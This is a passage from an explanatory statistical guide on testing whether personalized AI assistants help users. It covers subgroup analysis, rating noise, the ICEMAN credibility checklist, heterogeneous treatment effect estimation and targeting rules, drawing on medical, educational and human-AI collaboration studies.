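where σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of outcomes with and without treatment, σ_τ is the standard deviation of the individual effects, and ρ is the correlation between the effects and the outcomes without treatment. If ρ is zero or positive, unequal effects must increase the spread. If it is negative, so that people who would do badly without treatment gain the most, treatment brings their outcomes closer to everyone else's, and this can cancel the increase. That is plausible for assistants, since a user who already finishes a report quickly has little time left to save.

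The ratio provides very little information unless ρ is known. A ratio of 0.97 is compatible with individual effects whose standard deviation is anywhere from 0.03 to 1.97 times that of the placebo group's outcomes.

McCutcheon, Pillinger and colleagues (2022), in *Reappraising the variability of effects of antipsychotic medication in schizophrenia*, therefore tried to estimate ρ, using improvement on placebo as the outcome without treatment. Three methods gave −0.62, −0.32 and −0.39. Applying −0.32, the value closest to zero, to 66 trials, they estimated that individual effects have a standard deviation of 13.5 points on a common symptom scale, around an average benefit of 8.6 points. On these figures, a quarter of patients gain at least 17.7 points from the drugs, and another quarter do at least half a point worse than they would on placebo.

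*Understanding variability*, a review of this type of analysis, presents the result as a correction of earlier work by the same group, which had found no sign of individual differences in the same 17,202 patients. The conclusion changed because the group estimated ρ instead of making an assumption about it, so the new conclusion is only as reliable as that estimate.

This is open to doubt because noise favors a negative correlation in two of the methods, although McCutcheon and colleagues write that they see no reason for any of their methods to favor one. The method that gave −0.62 used patients who took placebo for several weeks and then switched to a drug. It defined the placebo response as the improvement up to the switch and the drug's effect as the improvement after it. If a patient had a bad day at the switch, the placebo response looked too small and the drug's effect too large. Even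 if patients differed only by random noise of equal size at each measurement, the correlation would be −0.5. The comparison across trials that gave −0.39 has a similar flaw, because it calculated the drug's effect by subtracting the placebo response.

The remaining method, which gave −0.32 and the main result, predicted each patient's effect from age, gender and initial severity, so it can't capture differences unrelated to those traits. The equation also has two solutions when ρ is negative and the ratio is slightly below 1, and the paper's formula uses the larger one. When the spreads are exactly equal, the smaller solution means that every patient has the same effect.

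So neither side has shown how much patients differ in their response to antipsychotics. A developer who compares the spread of outcomes between personalized and generic versions will have the same problem. A clearly larger spread with one version is evidence that effects differ between users, but similar spreads don't show whether they do.

### Users who disagree with their own ratings

Trials that use ratings have another source of within-person noise, because people often rate the same thing differently on different occasions. This inconsistency limits how well recommender systems, which suggest films or products, can predict ratings. In 2004, Jonathan Herlocker and colleagues wrote of a "magic barrier" beyond which predictions might not improve.

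Suppose a rating is the sum of a lasting opinion and random noise with standard deviation s. Even a prediction that matched the lasting opinion exactly would have a typical error of s when compared with a new rating. Researchers can estimate s by asking people to rate the same items twice. Both ratings contain noise, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2 × s. If that is 0.8 stars, the lowest typical error a prediction can have is 0.8/√2, or about 0.57 stars.

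People's choices about AI systems are inconsistent too. *DRACULA* (2026) studied which actions users want from AI agents that carry out research for them. Five months after their first choices, 18 users chose again for four of their own requests. Agreement between their old and new choices was 0.672 on the F1 scale, where 1 means perfect agreement. GPT-5, given information about each user's earlier choices, predicted the original choices almost as well, scoring 0.664.

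GPT-5 may not have reached the limit, because a user's second set of choices is noisy too. A system that knew the user's lasting preferences could predict the original choices better than the second set did. Self-agreement also varied widely between users. It was 0.434 for one and 0.945 for another, and GPT-5 did poorly with the most consistent users, for whom better personalization has the most room to help. According to the study, some changes were not noise, because users' goals and intended audience can change over five months.

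Inconsistency may also mean that there was no preference to measure. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined cases where the same person gave identical answers different scores in PRISM, a collection of conversations rated by people from many countries. In 57 percent of these cases, the content offered no plausible basis for a stable preference. In 32 percent, people could reasonably have judged the answer in several conflicting ways. Some scores probably reflect carelessness, as when someone gave a failed answer 1 point once and 47 another time. These percentages describe only the inconsistent cases, so they don't show how often people are inconsistent.

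In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 online participants chose between pairs of AI-written texts. Four times per participant, the researchers secretly swapped the texts and asked the participant to explain a choice they had not made. Thirty-nine participants noticed none of their swaps, and their explanations were as long as those for choices they had made. Some gave reasons that fit the text they had originally chosen, so part of their preference may have survived the swap. Others may have noticed but not bothered to object. Still, the experiment is a reason not to treat a single choice, or the user's explanation of it, as evidence of a lasting taste.

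People can be consistent when the question is clearer. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators judged how similar two AI answers were and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. Their repeated judgments were highly stable, but different annotators often disagreed, particularly about similarity of meaning. Lasting differences between people would produce this combination, whereas disagreement alone could also come from careless ratings. However, the task concerned similarity rather than preference.

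The time between ratings matters as well. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), participants often revised their ratings of an assistant's answers after acting on those answers, especially their ratings of accuracy and relevance. Such a change may reflect what they learned rather than noise. To measure noise, researchers should ask for the rating again before the user can act on the answer, but after enough other items that she won't remember her first score. Ratings given after she has used the answer should be analyzed separately.

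The same caution applies to the assistant. If its memory records "prefers brief answers" after Ana gives one short reply a thumbs-up, it may act on noise for months. It is safer to apply shrinkage to the profile, so that the assistant starts from what works for most users and moves toward Ana's apparent preference only as she repeats it.

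## Judging claims that some groups of users benefit more

Measuring the effect on one user takes weeks of repeated comparisons, so developers more often divide the users in a trial into groups. They might report that memory helps beginners more than experts, or that a cheerful assistant suits younger people better. Such a difference between two conditional average treatment effects is called an interaction or, in medicine, a subgroup effect. Medical researchers have claimed many subgroup effects that later proved false.

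### How chance produces group differences

A trial can appear to show that some groups benefit more even when personalization saves everyone the same amount of time. Suppose the developer tests whether the time saved differs by each of 20 user traits, such as age, sex and type of phone. Each test has a 5 percent chance of giving a p-value below 0.05. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. With three outcomes instead of one, there are 60 tests, and the chance rises to 95 percent.

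The researchers behind ISIS-2, a trial of aspirin in about 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks, demonstrated the problem on purpose. Aspirin clearly reduced deaths in the first month. Peto (2011), in *Current misconception 3*, describes how they then divided the patients by astrological sign and put together the signs with the least promising results:

| Birth sign | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths with placebo |
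|---|---|---|
| Libra or Gemini | 150 | 147 |
| All other signs | 654 | 869 |
| Total | 804 | 1,016 |

Aspirin appeared useless for Libras and Geminis, while it seemed to halve deaths among Capricorns. Differences this large are unsurprising because each star sign had only about 1,400 patients. Even if aspirin works equally well for everyone, a given sign has about a 6 percent chance of showing no benefit, and the chance that at least one of the twelve signs shows none is about 55 percent.

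A statistical test would not have exposed the error. A rough calculation from the table, comparing aspirin's effect in Libras and Geminis with its effect in everyone else, gives a p-value between 0.01 and 0.02. This would be some evidence of a real difference if the researchers had chosen the two signs before the trial, but they chose them after seeing the results, from 66 possible pairs.

Doctors have believed findings about subgroups that were no better supported than claims about star signs. In a 1978 trial of 585 people at risk of stroke, aspirin seemed to help men but not women. According to *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses*, the trial included only 179 women, yet the US Food and Drug Administration approved aspirin for this use only in men and did not include women until 1998. Later studies did not find the same difference.

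### Why real differences are easy to miss

A trial large enough to show that personalization works is usually too small to show which groups benefit more. Suppose a trial has N users, half on each version, and outcomes have a standard deviation of σ. The average effect is the difference between two means of N/2 users each, so its variance is σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N. If half the users are beginners and half are experts, the effect in each group is estimated from half as many users, so its variance is 8σ²/N. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, so its variance is 16σ²/N and its standard error is twice that of the average effect.

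Halving a standard error takes four times as many users. Detecting an interaction as large as the average effect therefore takes about four times the sample, and detecting an interaction half as large takes about sixteen times. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018), a post on statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, takes its title from the second figure. The table applies the rule to an average saving of 2 minutes, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes and 80 percent power.

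| What the trial should detect | Beginners save | Experts save | Users needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average saving of 2 minutes | – | – | 784 |
| A difference of 2 minutes between groups | 3 minutes | 1 minute | 3,136 |
| A difference of 1 minute between groups | 2.5 minutes | 1.5 minutes | 12,544 |

If the developer recruits only 784 users and the true difference is 1 minute, the trial has about an 11 percent chance of detecting it. An estimate has to reach 2.8 minutes to be significant in a trial of this size, so any significant estimate will be larger than the true difference. The lack of a significant interaction is therefore poor evidence that two groups benefit equally, and a significant interaction in a small trial is probably overestimated even when it is real.

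### Steps for judging a claim

Methodologists have proposed about 30 sets of criteria for judging subgroup claims. Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues turned them into a short checklist called ICEMAN, described in *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses* (2020). Fifteen researchers agreed on the checklist, and 17 potential users tested it. It has five main questions for randomized trials. The manual, *Instrument for the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses (ICEMAN)*, gives four possible answers to each question and illustrates them with medical cases.

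Before relying on a claim that one group of users benefits more, a reader should check that the researchers recorded the trait defining that group before assigning treatments. If a developer reports that personalization helps heavy users most, but usage was measured after assignment, personalization may have caused some of the heavy use. Some people in the personalized group may chat a lot only because the assistant remembers them. The heavy users in the two groups would then be different sorts of people, and comparing them would no longer be a randomized comparison. A fixed trait, such as age, doesn't have this problem.

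The reader can then work through the five questions:

1. Did the researchers test the interaction directly? A significant effect among beginners and a non-significant one among experts says little about whether the two differ, for the same reason as in the marketing experiment with right and wrong profiles. ICEMAN treats chance as a very likely explanation if the interaction's p-value is above 0.05, and as an unlikely one only at 0.005 or below. Kelley and colleagues, for example, remark that less skilled marketers gained most from personalization, but the interaction had a p-value of 0.11.
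2. How many traits did they test? Three or fewer is best, and more than about ten without any correction counts heavily against a claim. The simplest correction, named after Carlo Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so that with 20 tests a p-value has to be below 0.0025. In one trial of surgery on neck arteries, researchers tested more than 20 traits and found that patients on low-dose aspirin benefited less. A later trial that randomized the aspirin dose pointed the other way.
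3. Did they predict the direction? "The effect may vary with experience" is not a prediction, but "beginners will gain more" is, especially in a dated protocol. Researchers comparing two drugs for septic shock expected one to be better for the sickest patients, and it appeared to be better for the less sick. That result deserves less trust than if they had predicted nothing.
4. Has the difference appeared before? The best support is a similar interaction in another randomized trial. For an assistant, that means new users, and preferably a different task or model as well.
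5. Did they avoid arbitrary cut-points? If experience is measured in months, the analysis should use the months. Researchers who divide users into "beginners" and "experts" can try several boundaries and keep the one that works. The research blog Data Colada jokes about someone who gets a disappointing p-value of 0.14, splits the participants by their fathers' age instead, and reaches 0.048.

The answers lead to an overall rating. One definite weakness, or two probable ones, usually limits a claim to moderate credibility, meaning a 50 to 75 percent probability that the difference is real. Two definite weaknesses limit it to low credibility, below 50 percent, and the manual then recommends using the overall result for every group. A tiny p-value isn't enough for the top rating. In a trial of tranexamic acid for severe bleeding, early treatment worked much better than late treatment (p < 0.0001),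 but the manual rates the claim as only moderately credible, in part because little earlier evidence supported it.

The thresholds are arbitrary, as Schandelmaier and colleagues admit, and nobody knows how well the ratings predict which claims will hold up. Researchers so rarely try to replicate subgroup findings that there may never be enough data to find out.

### The case for looking at groups anyway

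An average can hide harm, as it did for Carla and Dan in case B, so the many false findings about groups don't justify ignoring groups and giving everyone whatever works best on average. Kent, Paulus and colleagues (2020), in *The Predictive Approaches to Treatment effect Heterogeneity (PATH) Statement*, argue that the well-known failures of subgroup analysis have given doctors the false impression that the balance of benefits and harms is similar for all patients in a trial. They also object to dividing patients by one trait at a time. A 70-year-old woman with diabetes, for example, belongs to three subgroups, and the treatment's estimated effect may be different in each.

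Their main recommendation is risk modeling. Researchers first combine many traits into a single prediction of each patient's risk of a bad outcome, such as a stroke. They then divide patients by predicted risk, often into quarters, and estimate the treatment's effect in each group. This tests one hypothesis instead of twenty. Researchers also have good reason to expect a difference, because a drug that halves everybody's risk prevents 10 strokes per 100 people at 20 percent risk, but only 1 per 100 at 2 percent risk. If side effects seriously harm 2 people in 100, the drug may be worthwhile only for the higher-risk group. Despite his skepticism, Peto accepts this use of risk because it applies the trial's overall result to each group instead of the group's own noisy result.

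Something similar could happen with assistants. If personalization cuts everyone's writing time by 10 percent, a user who needs 60 minutes for a report saves 6 minutes, and one who needs 15 minutes saves 1.5. If each also spends 3 minutes checking and correcting what the assistant remembers, the slower user still saves 3 minutes overall, while the faster one loses 1.5. A developer could look for this by using data collected before the trial to predict how long each user would take with the generic version.

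Effect modeling, the alternative, uses the trial data to estimate how each trait changes the effect. It can find differences unrelated to risk, but it can also produce the same kinds of false findings as ordinary subgroup analysis, including when the estimates come from machine learning.

Selby, Maas and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs*, reviewed 65 reports that cited the PATH statement and used one of these approaches. They judged 20 of 23 claims from risk models credible, but only 10 of 31 from effect models. Nine of those ten had passed a check on patients outside the original data. In 24 reports, the differences were both credible and large enough to affect treatment. In 19 of these, the treatment looked beneficial overall, but the models identified 5 to 67 percent of patients as expected to get no benefit or possibly be harmed. In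 one trial, the blood thinner apixaban roughly halved the rate of blood clots in cancer patients, but the two-thirds of patients at lowest risk got no benefit and had more bleeding.

We can't use these figures to estimate how often treatments in general have such hidden groups, because researchers who cite the statement are likely to be looking for them. Kent also helped write the review. Its scoring, adapted from ICEMAN, favors risk models because they test a single score with strong prior support. Still, the individual cases are a good reason not to rely on averages alone.

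### Matching an AI's personality to the user's

A large experiment on AI personalities is a useful test of the ICEMAN questions. In *Personality Pairing Improves Human-AI Collaboration*, Ju and Aral (2025) recruited 1,258 people in the United States and paired each with an AI based on GPT-4o. The participants answered ten questions about the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The researchers prompted each AI to be high or low in each trait, chosen at random. Each human-AI team then had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank. The teams produced 7,266 ads, about 1,200 other people rated them, and the researchers ran a sample on the social network X.

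Five human traits and five AI traits make 25 pairings for every outcome. The paper's November 2025 version covers 14 outcomes: six aspects of teamwork, three ratings of the ads, the number of ads, and four measures from X. That makes 350 interaction tests, not counting those for other traits, such as country of birth. If pairing made no difference, 17 or 18 would be significant by chance. The paper describes more than 40 significant interactions. That number would be strong evidence that some pairings matter if the tests were independent, but the six teamwork scores come from one questionnaire and the three ratings describe the same ads.

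The later version, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, corrects for the number of tests with the Benjamini–Hochberg method. For 25 tests, researchers sort the p-values and compare the smallest with 0.05/25 = 0.002, the next with 0.004, then 0.006, and so on. They find the largest p-value within its limit and count that result, and all those with smaller p-values, as significant. This keeps the expected share of false findings among the significant results to about 5 percent. None of the effects on teamwork remained significant after the correction, although the earlier version had presented them as its first result.

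Some effects on the ads survived. MIT Sloan's *What personality pairings most improve human–AI collaboration?* (2026), a press release from Aral's business school, highlights three favorable pairings: extraverted people with extraverted AI, conscientious people with conscientious AI, and open people with conscientious AI. Extraverted and neurotic people made worse ads with conscientious AI, and conscientious people made worse ads with agreeable AI.

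But an interaction can be favorable even when the pairing didn't help. In the 2025 version, conscientious AI lowered the quality of the ads' text on average. Suppose it lowered ratings by 0.10 points for a typical person and by 0.04 for a very conscientious one. The interaction would be positive, but the very conscientious person would still do better with the less conscientious AI.

The standard errors in that version may also be too small. They account for several people rating the same ad, but not for the same participant making several ads, and the average participant made almost six. If the ratings of two ads made by the same participant have a correlation of 0.3, the standard errors are about a third too small. A pairing with no effect would then appear significant about 20 percent of the time instead of 5 percent, and correcting for the number of tests does not fix this.

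The experiment does well on some of the ICEMAN questions because the researchers measured personality before the task, tested interactions directly and used the full range of scores instead of cut-points. But Ju and Aral describe their approach as generating hypotheses rather than testing specific predictions, and they present the study as the first of its kind, so there is little earlier evidence. For these two reasons, even the pairings that remained significant after correction have at most moderate credibility. The teamwork results are less credible, as is the claim that extraverted AI suits people born in Latin America but not those born in East Asia, which is one of dozens of comparisons by region.

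The press release goes further and calls the study the first real evidence that AI personalization can improve business performance. It cites field results in which better text raised the click rate by about 7 percent and cut the cost per click by about 30 cents. These results link an ad's quality to its success, whichever AI helped make it. Nobody in the experiment received an AI chosen to match their personality.

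Ju and Aral disclose that they cofounded Pairium, which distributes the software used in the experiment and provides AI personalization services. They have posted their data and code, so others can check the analysis. Their tie to the company is one more reason to wait for an independent team to retest the most promising pairings with new participants.

### Groups that personalization serves worse

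Differences between groups matter most when personalization harms some groups. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) show in *When Personalization Harms Performance* that this can happen with software that predicts medical conditions. They trained two versions of a simple model to detect sleep apnea, a breathing disorder. The generic version had no information about age or sex, and the personalized version had both. The table gives the percentage of wrong predictions in each group.

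| Group | People | Generic | Personalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1 | 26.8 |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9 | 26.7 |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3 | 29.1 |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4 | 15.2 |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3 | 21.9 |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0 | 8.2 |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4 | 19.4 |

Personalization reduced errors overall but increased them for young men and older women. One cause is that simple models add up the effects of traits separately. In an artificial example from the paper, young men and old women have a condition, while young women and old men don't. A model that can only add one amount for being young and another for being female makes the fewest errors overall by predicting the condition for young women too. Total errors fall from 50 to 24, but all 24 are for young women, for whom the generic model made no errors. An assistant could make a similar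 mistake by lengthening its explanations for beginners and also for people writing in a second language. A beginner writing in a second language would then get a much longer explanation than she wants.

Suriyakumar and colleagues propose two conditions for using personal information fairly. Each group should do at least as well with the personalized model as with the generic one, and at least as well with its own personalization as with any other group's. The second condition resembles a wrong-profile control applied to whole groups. For example, a model is using older women's information badly if they get better predictions by claiming to be men.

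But these conditions are hard to check. In the sleep apnea data, the harm is about one additional error among 49 young men and about three among 123 older women. The same pattern appeared in data the model had not been trained on, but differences this small could easily be due to chance. Six groups also mean 6 comparisons with the generic model and 30 between groups, so multiple testing is again a problem.

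### How many groups a trial can check

In 2022, Monteiro Paes and colleagues proposed judging a personalized model by the group it helps least. A group's gain is the generic model's average error for that group minus the personalized model's. The benefit of personalization is the smallest gain across all groups, so a positive value means that every group gains. They also studied when a dataset is large enough to test this. Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, explain that the earlier theory covered only yes-or-no measures, such as whether a prediction is right, and assumed groups of equal size. They extend it to continuous outcomes and unequal groups, and calculate a minimum probability that a test will give the wrong answer. This minimum depends on the sizes of the groups, the number of traits and the gain that the researcher hopes to confirm.

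The number of traits matters so much because k yes-or-no traits divide people into 2ᵏ groups, so three traits make 8 groups and ten make 1,024. The table shows the consequences for a trial with 10,000 users, half on each version, in which personalization saves every user 2 minutes. The standard deviation is again 10 minutes, and all groups are the same size.

| Traits | Groups | Users per group | Standard error of a group's saving | Chance of a significant saving in every group | Groups that appear to lose time |
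|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2,500 | 0.4 minutes | over 99% | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 1,250 | 0.6 minutes | 62% | 0 |
| 4 | 16 | 625 | 0.8 minutes | 0.4% | 0.1 on average |
| 6 | 64 | 156 | 1.6 minutes | almost 0 | 7 on average |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 | 6.4 minutes | almost 0 | 386 on average |

When groups are defined by two traits, the developer can almost certainly confirm that every group gains. With four traits, the developer is very unlikely to confirm this, even though personalization helps everyone. With ten, more than a third of the groups appear to be worse off. An 80 percent chance of confirming a gain in all 1,024 groups would require about 3 million users, and more if some groups are rare. Cornelis and colleagues found real datasets in which the effects on groups were impossible to test reliably.

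A stored profile can easily contain more than ten facts about a user, and ten yes-or-no facts are enough to define 1,024 groups. A developer who promises that personalization benefits every kind of user is therefore usually making a claim that no feasible trial could confirm. It is just as hard for a critic to show that some groups lose, because a search through 1,024 groups will find hundreds that seem to lose, whether or not any do.

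Comparing the same users repeatedly reduces the problem. In the earlier example, where 100 users each completed eight pairs of days, the estimated effects had a standard deviation of 2.5 minutes. With ten such users in a group, the standard error of the group's average saving would be 0.8 minutes instead of 6.4. That is still not enough to confirm a gain in a thousand groups, but it makes smaller groups worth studying. Before the trial, the developer can also choose a few groups that it has a specific reason to fear personalization will serve badly, such as people writing in a second language or people who use a screen reader. It can then recruit enough of them to find out.

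## Predicting who benefits and testing whether tailoring beats one version for all

Comparing beginners with experts uses one fact about each user, but a developer may have dozens. Machine-learning methods can combine these facts to predict how much time personalization would save each user. The developer can then write a targeting rule, such as giving the personalized version only to users predicted to save time. Even when the predictions are informative, such a rule can do worse than giving everyone the same version.

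### Estimating effects from many traits at once

Predicting who benefits means estimating the conditional average treatment effect (CATE), which is the average effect among users with the same recorded traits. Suppose a trial has 10,000 users, half on each version, and the developer recorded 20 yes-or-no traits for each user beforehand. Those traits allow more than a million combinations, so most users have no exact match in the other group, and their estimates have to come from users with similar traits.

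In the simplest method, researchers fit one model to the personalized group and another to the generic group, each predicting a user's outcome from her traits. The estimated effect of personalization on a user is the first model's prediction for her minus the second's.

This method can show an effect where none exists, because each model makes its own errors and subtraction may not cancel them. *Optimal Doubly Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (Kennedy, 2020) illustrates this with 1,000 simulated people and a treatment that does nothing. The outcome rises and falls sharply with a single trait, and the share of people who get the treatment ranges from 90 percent at one end of the trait's range to 10 percent at the other. Each model fits poorly where it has few people to learn from, so the estimated effect varies with the trait when it should be zero throughout. Splitting people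 evenly between versions reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. How long a report takes depends mostly on the user and the task, so even small errors in predicting that time can be as large as the effect of personalization.

The doubly robust learner corrects the first guess with users' actual results. In a randomized trial it works as follows:

1. Split the users at random into two halves, and fit the two outcome models to the first half.
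2. For each user in the second half, calculate a "pseudo-outcome", a noisy stand-in for that user's effect.
3. Fit a third model that predicts the pseudo-outcome from users' traits. Its predictions are the estimated CATEs.
4. Swap the halves, repeat the steps, and average the two sets of predictions.

The pseudo-outcome is

φ = [(A − π(X)) / (π(X)(1 − π(X)))] × [Y − μ_A(X)] + μ₁(X) − μ₀(X)

- A is 1 if the user had the personalized version and 0 if she had the generic one. π(X) is the probability that a user with traits X gets the personalized version, which is 0.5 in this trial. The first bracket is therefore +2 for personalized users and −2 for generic users.
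- Y is the user's outcome, and μ_A(X) is the outcome that the model for her version predicted. The second bracket is how much better she did than predicted.
- μ₁(X) − μ₀(X) is the first guess at her effect, from the two separate models.

Suppose the models predict that Ana will have 23 minutes left with the personalized version and 20 with the generic one. She gets the personalized version and has 27 minutes left, so her pseudo-outcome is 2 × (27 − 23) + 3 = 11 minutes. For Dan, the models predict 29 minutes left with the personalized version and 28 with the generic one. He gets the generic version and has 31 minutes left, so his pseudo-outcome is −2 × (31 − 28) + 1 = −5 minutes.

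The formula doubles whatever luck Ana and Dan had that day, so these figures are not estimates of what personalization does for either of them. The luck cancels out when the third model averages over many similar users. The method is called doubly robust because these averages are correct if either the probabilities or the outcome models are correct. In a randomized trial, researchers know the probabilities, so poor outcome models make their estimates noisier but don't bias the pseudo-outcomes. In 500 repetitions of Kennedy's simulation, this method's squared bias was about a hundredth that of simple subtraction.

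Causal forests instead compare outcomes directly among similar users. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, applied one to trials at the City University of New York. The university texted and emailed randomly selected students to remind them to renew their federal financial aid applications by June 30. Among 25,167 students in 2017, the reminders raised the share who applied on time from 37 to 43 percent.

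To build the forest, the researchers drew 3,000 random samples of students and grew a "tree" from each. A tree splits students by one trait after another, such as age and then grades. The algorithm chooses the splits that make the effect of the reminders differ as much as possible between the resulting groups, and stops when the groups reach a minimum size. To estimate the effect for one student, it gives more weight to students who more often land in the same final group as that student. The estimate is the weighted share of reminded students who applied on time minus the same share for students without reminders. Under a rule called honesty, a student's own outcome cannot influence that student's weight. In 2017, the predicted effects ranged from about 0 to 15 percentage points.

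### Checking predictions on new users

Flexible methods predict different effects for different users even when personalization saves everyone exactly 2 minutes. If several night-shift workers in the personalized group happened to have good days, these methods will predict larger savings for night-shift workers. A developer who checks this prediction on the same users will find it confirmed, because the test includes the same good days.

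The test therefore has to use people whose outcomes were not used to make the predictions. Athey and colleagues randomly divided the students into ten parts and predicted the effects in each part with a forest fitted to the other nine. This procedure, called cross-fitting, uses every student for both fitting and testing but never uses a student's outcome to predict the effect on that student. It can't show whether the predictions will hold in another year. The average effect of the reminders was 12.1 percentage points in 2018, nearly twice the 6.4 points of 2017. The effects of personalization could shift similarly when a developer releases a new model.

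Researchers never observe the true effect on any one person, so they check predictions by group, testing whether people with higher predictions gain more on average. One such check, calibration, measures whether the predicted differences are the right size. Suppose a model predicts that one group of users will save 4 minutes more than another. The calibration slope is 1 if that group does save 4 minutes more, 0.5 if it saves 2 minutes more, and 0 if the groups save the same amount.

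In the reminder trials, the slopes ranged from 0.55 to 0.79, depending on the year, the traits used and the method of calculation. All were significantly above 0, so the forest's predictions reflected real differences between students. All were also below 1, which suggests that the predictions exaggerated those differences, but the standard errors were 0.22 to 0.29, so none of the slopes rules out perfect calibration. Predictions with a slope below 1 need to be shrunk, as do noisy estimates for single users.

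A developer who only wants to know whom to serve first needs the right order, not the right sizes. Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, propose a measure of this called RATE. Researchers rank new users by predicted benefit and, for every share u from the top of the list, calculate

TOC(u) = average effect in the top share u − average effect among all users

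TOC stands for "targeting operator characteristic". RATE is a weighted average of TOC(u) over all values of u. With equal weights, it emphasizes the users at the very top of the list. Another common version, the Qini coefficient, weights each value by u, so both ends of the list count equally. If the ranking is unrelated to who benefits, RATE is zero. RATE works for any ranking, including one a manager wrote by hand.

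Yadlowsky and colleagues found no significant evidence that their rankings identified who benefited most in two large trials of blood pressure treatment, but they found clear differences between customers in a large advertising trial. The students' ranking passed a RATE test in 2017. In 2018 it passed when the forest also had mid-semester information, such as who had dropped out.

### Whether targeting beats the best single version

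A developer with a good ranking may still be better off not using it. Suppose personalization saves 5 minutes per report for 60 percent of users and adds 1 minute for the other 40 percent. The table compares ways of assigning the personalized version by the average time saved across all users, including those who keep the generic version.

| Who gets the personalized version | Gainers who get it, as a share of all users | Losers who get it, as a share of all users | Average saving |
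|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60% | 40% | 2.6 minutes |
| Exactly those who gain | 60% | 0% | 3.0 minutes |
| Users chosen by a rule that is wrong about 20% of each type | 48% | 8% | 2.32 minutes |
| The same number of users, chosen at random | 33.6% | 22.4% | 1.46 minutes |

Perfect targeting saves only 0.4 minutes more per user than giving everyone the personalized version. The rule that classifies 80 percent of users correctly does worse than no targeting. It spares 32 percent of users a 1-minute loss, which adds an average of 0.32 minutes per user, but it denies 12 percent of users a 5-minute saving, which subtracts 0.60 minutes per user. If the error rate is the same for both types of user, the rule has to be wrong less than 12 percent of the time to beat giving everyone the personalized version.

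The rule is wrong to withhold the personalized version from users just because they will probably lose time with it. Among the 44 percent of users whom the rule sends to the generic version, 73 percent would lose time with personalization, but the rest would save so much that the group's average effect is still a saving of 0.64 minutes. When wrongly withholding personalization loses five times as much time as wrongly providing it, the developer should withhold it only from users who are more than 83 percent likely to lose time. This predictor never gives a probability that high, so the best policy is to give everyone the personalized version.

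Yet the same predictor would easily pass the ranking test. With equal weights, its RATE is about 1.1 minutes, compared with 1.8 for a perfect ranking and zero for a useless one. A good RATE shows that the developer can tell which users benefit more, but not that tailoring to those predictions improves on the best single version.

Imai and Li (2019), in *Experimental Evaluation of Individualized Treatment Rules*, explain how to measure the value of a rule, which is the average outcome if everyone got the version the rule assigns them. A developer can estimate this value from an existing trial that gave each version to a random half of the users. About half of all users will have received the version the rule would have chosen, and their average outcome estimates the rule's value, provided the developer did not use the same people to create the rule.

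Their main measure, however, compares the rule with giving the treatment to the same share of people at random. *Neyman Meets Causal Machine Learning* (2024) explains that this measure reflects how well the rule's choices agree with people's true effects. The rule in the table beats random assignment, 2.32 minutes to 1.46, but does worse than giving everyone the personalized version. Random assignment is a sensible comparison when a treatment is scarce or expensive. A developer who could give everyone personalization should compare the rule with giving everyone the better of the two versions.

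Imai and Li applied their method to data from a Tennessee trial that had randomly assigned children to small or regular kindergarten classes. The data covered 1,911 children and included ten traits of the children and their schools. Three machine-learning methods used 70 percent of the children to learn rules for choosing who to put in small classes, with the aim of raising third-grade reading, math and writing scores. On the remaining 30 percent, none of the nine resulting rules significantly beat random assignment when any number of children could be put in small classes. One rule put every child in a small class. By a rough calculation from the published figures, two others did slightly better than that and six did worse, but all the differences were within the range of chance.

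A second analysis rotated which children were used for learning and which for testing. This time, causal forests beat random assignment in math and, narrowly, in writing. By the same rough calculation, though, their advantage over small classes for everyone was only about 1.1 points in math and 0.2 in writing. Targeting was more useful when only 20 percent of children could have small classes. Under that limit, the causal forest beat random assignment in both subjects in both analyses.

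Showing that a targeting rule beats giving everyone the personalized version takes many users. The two approaches differ only for users who don't get personalization under the rule, so the developer has to show that personalization makes those users worse off on average. In the 60/40 example, even with perfect targeting, they lose only 1 minute each from personalization. With a standard deviation of 10 minutes, as in the earlier sample-size calculations, detecting that loss with 80 percent power takes 3,136 such users. Because they make up 40 percent of all users, the trial needs 7,840 users in total.

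If users consider the extra computing or loss of privacy from personalization worse than losing 0.64 minutes per report, the imperfect rule in the table becomes better than personalizing for everyone. Letting users choose their own version is also a targeting rule, and a developer can test it by giving a random half of users the choice and the other half the best single version.

### The precedent of learning styles

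For decades, teachers have tried to match their methods to students' learning styles, on the theory that some students learn best from pictures and others from words or hands-on practice. In 2008, the psychologist Harold Pashler and three colleagues reviewed the evidence and set out what would support the theory. Researchers must sort students by style, randomly assign them to different teaching methods, and give everyone the same test. The best method for students with one style must then differ from the best method for students with another.

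The last condition is stricter than finding an interaction. Suppose pictures raise the test scores of "visual" students by 10 points and of "verbal" students by 2 points. The styles predict who gains more, but both groups should get pictures, so a teacher has no reason to test anyone's style. Matching would help only if pictures lowered the scores of verbal students. Pashler and his colleagues found that very few studies had used a design that could test this, and several of those contradicted the theory. They concluded that there was no adequate evidence to justify using learning styles in education.

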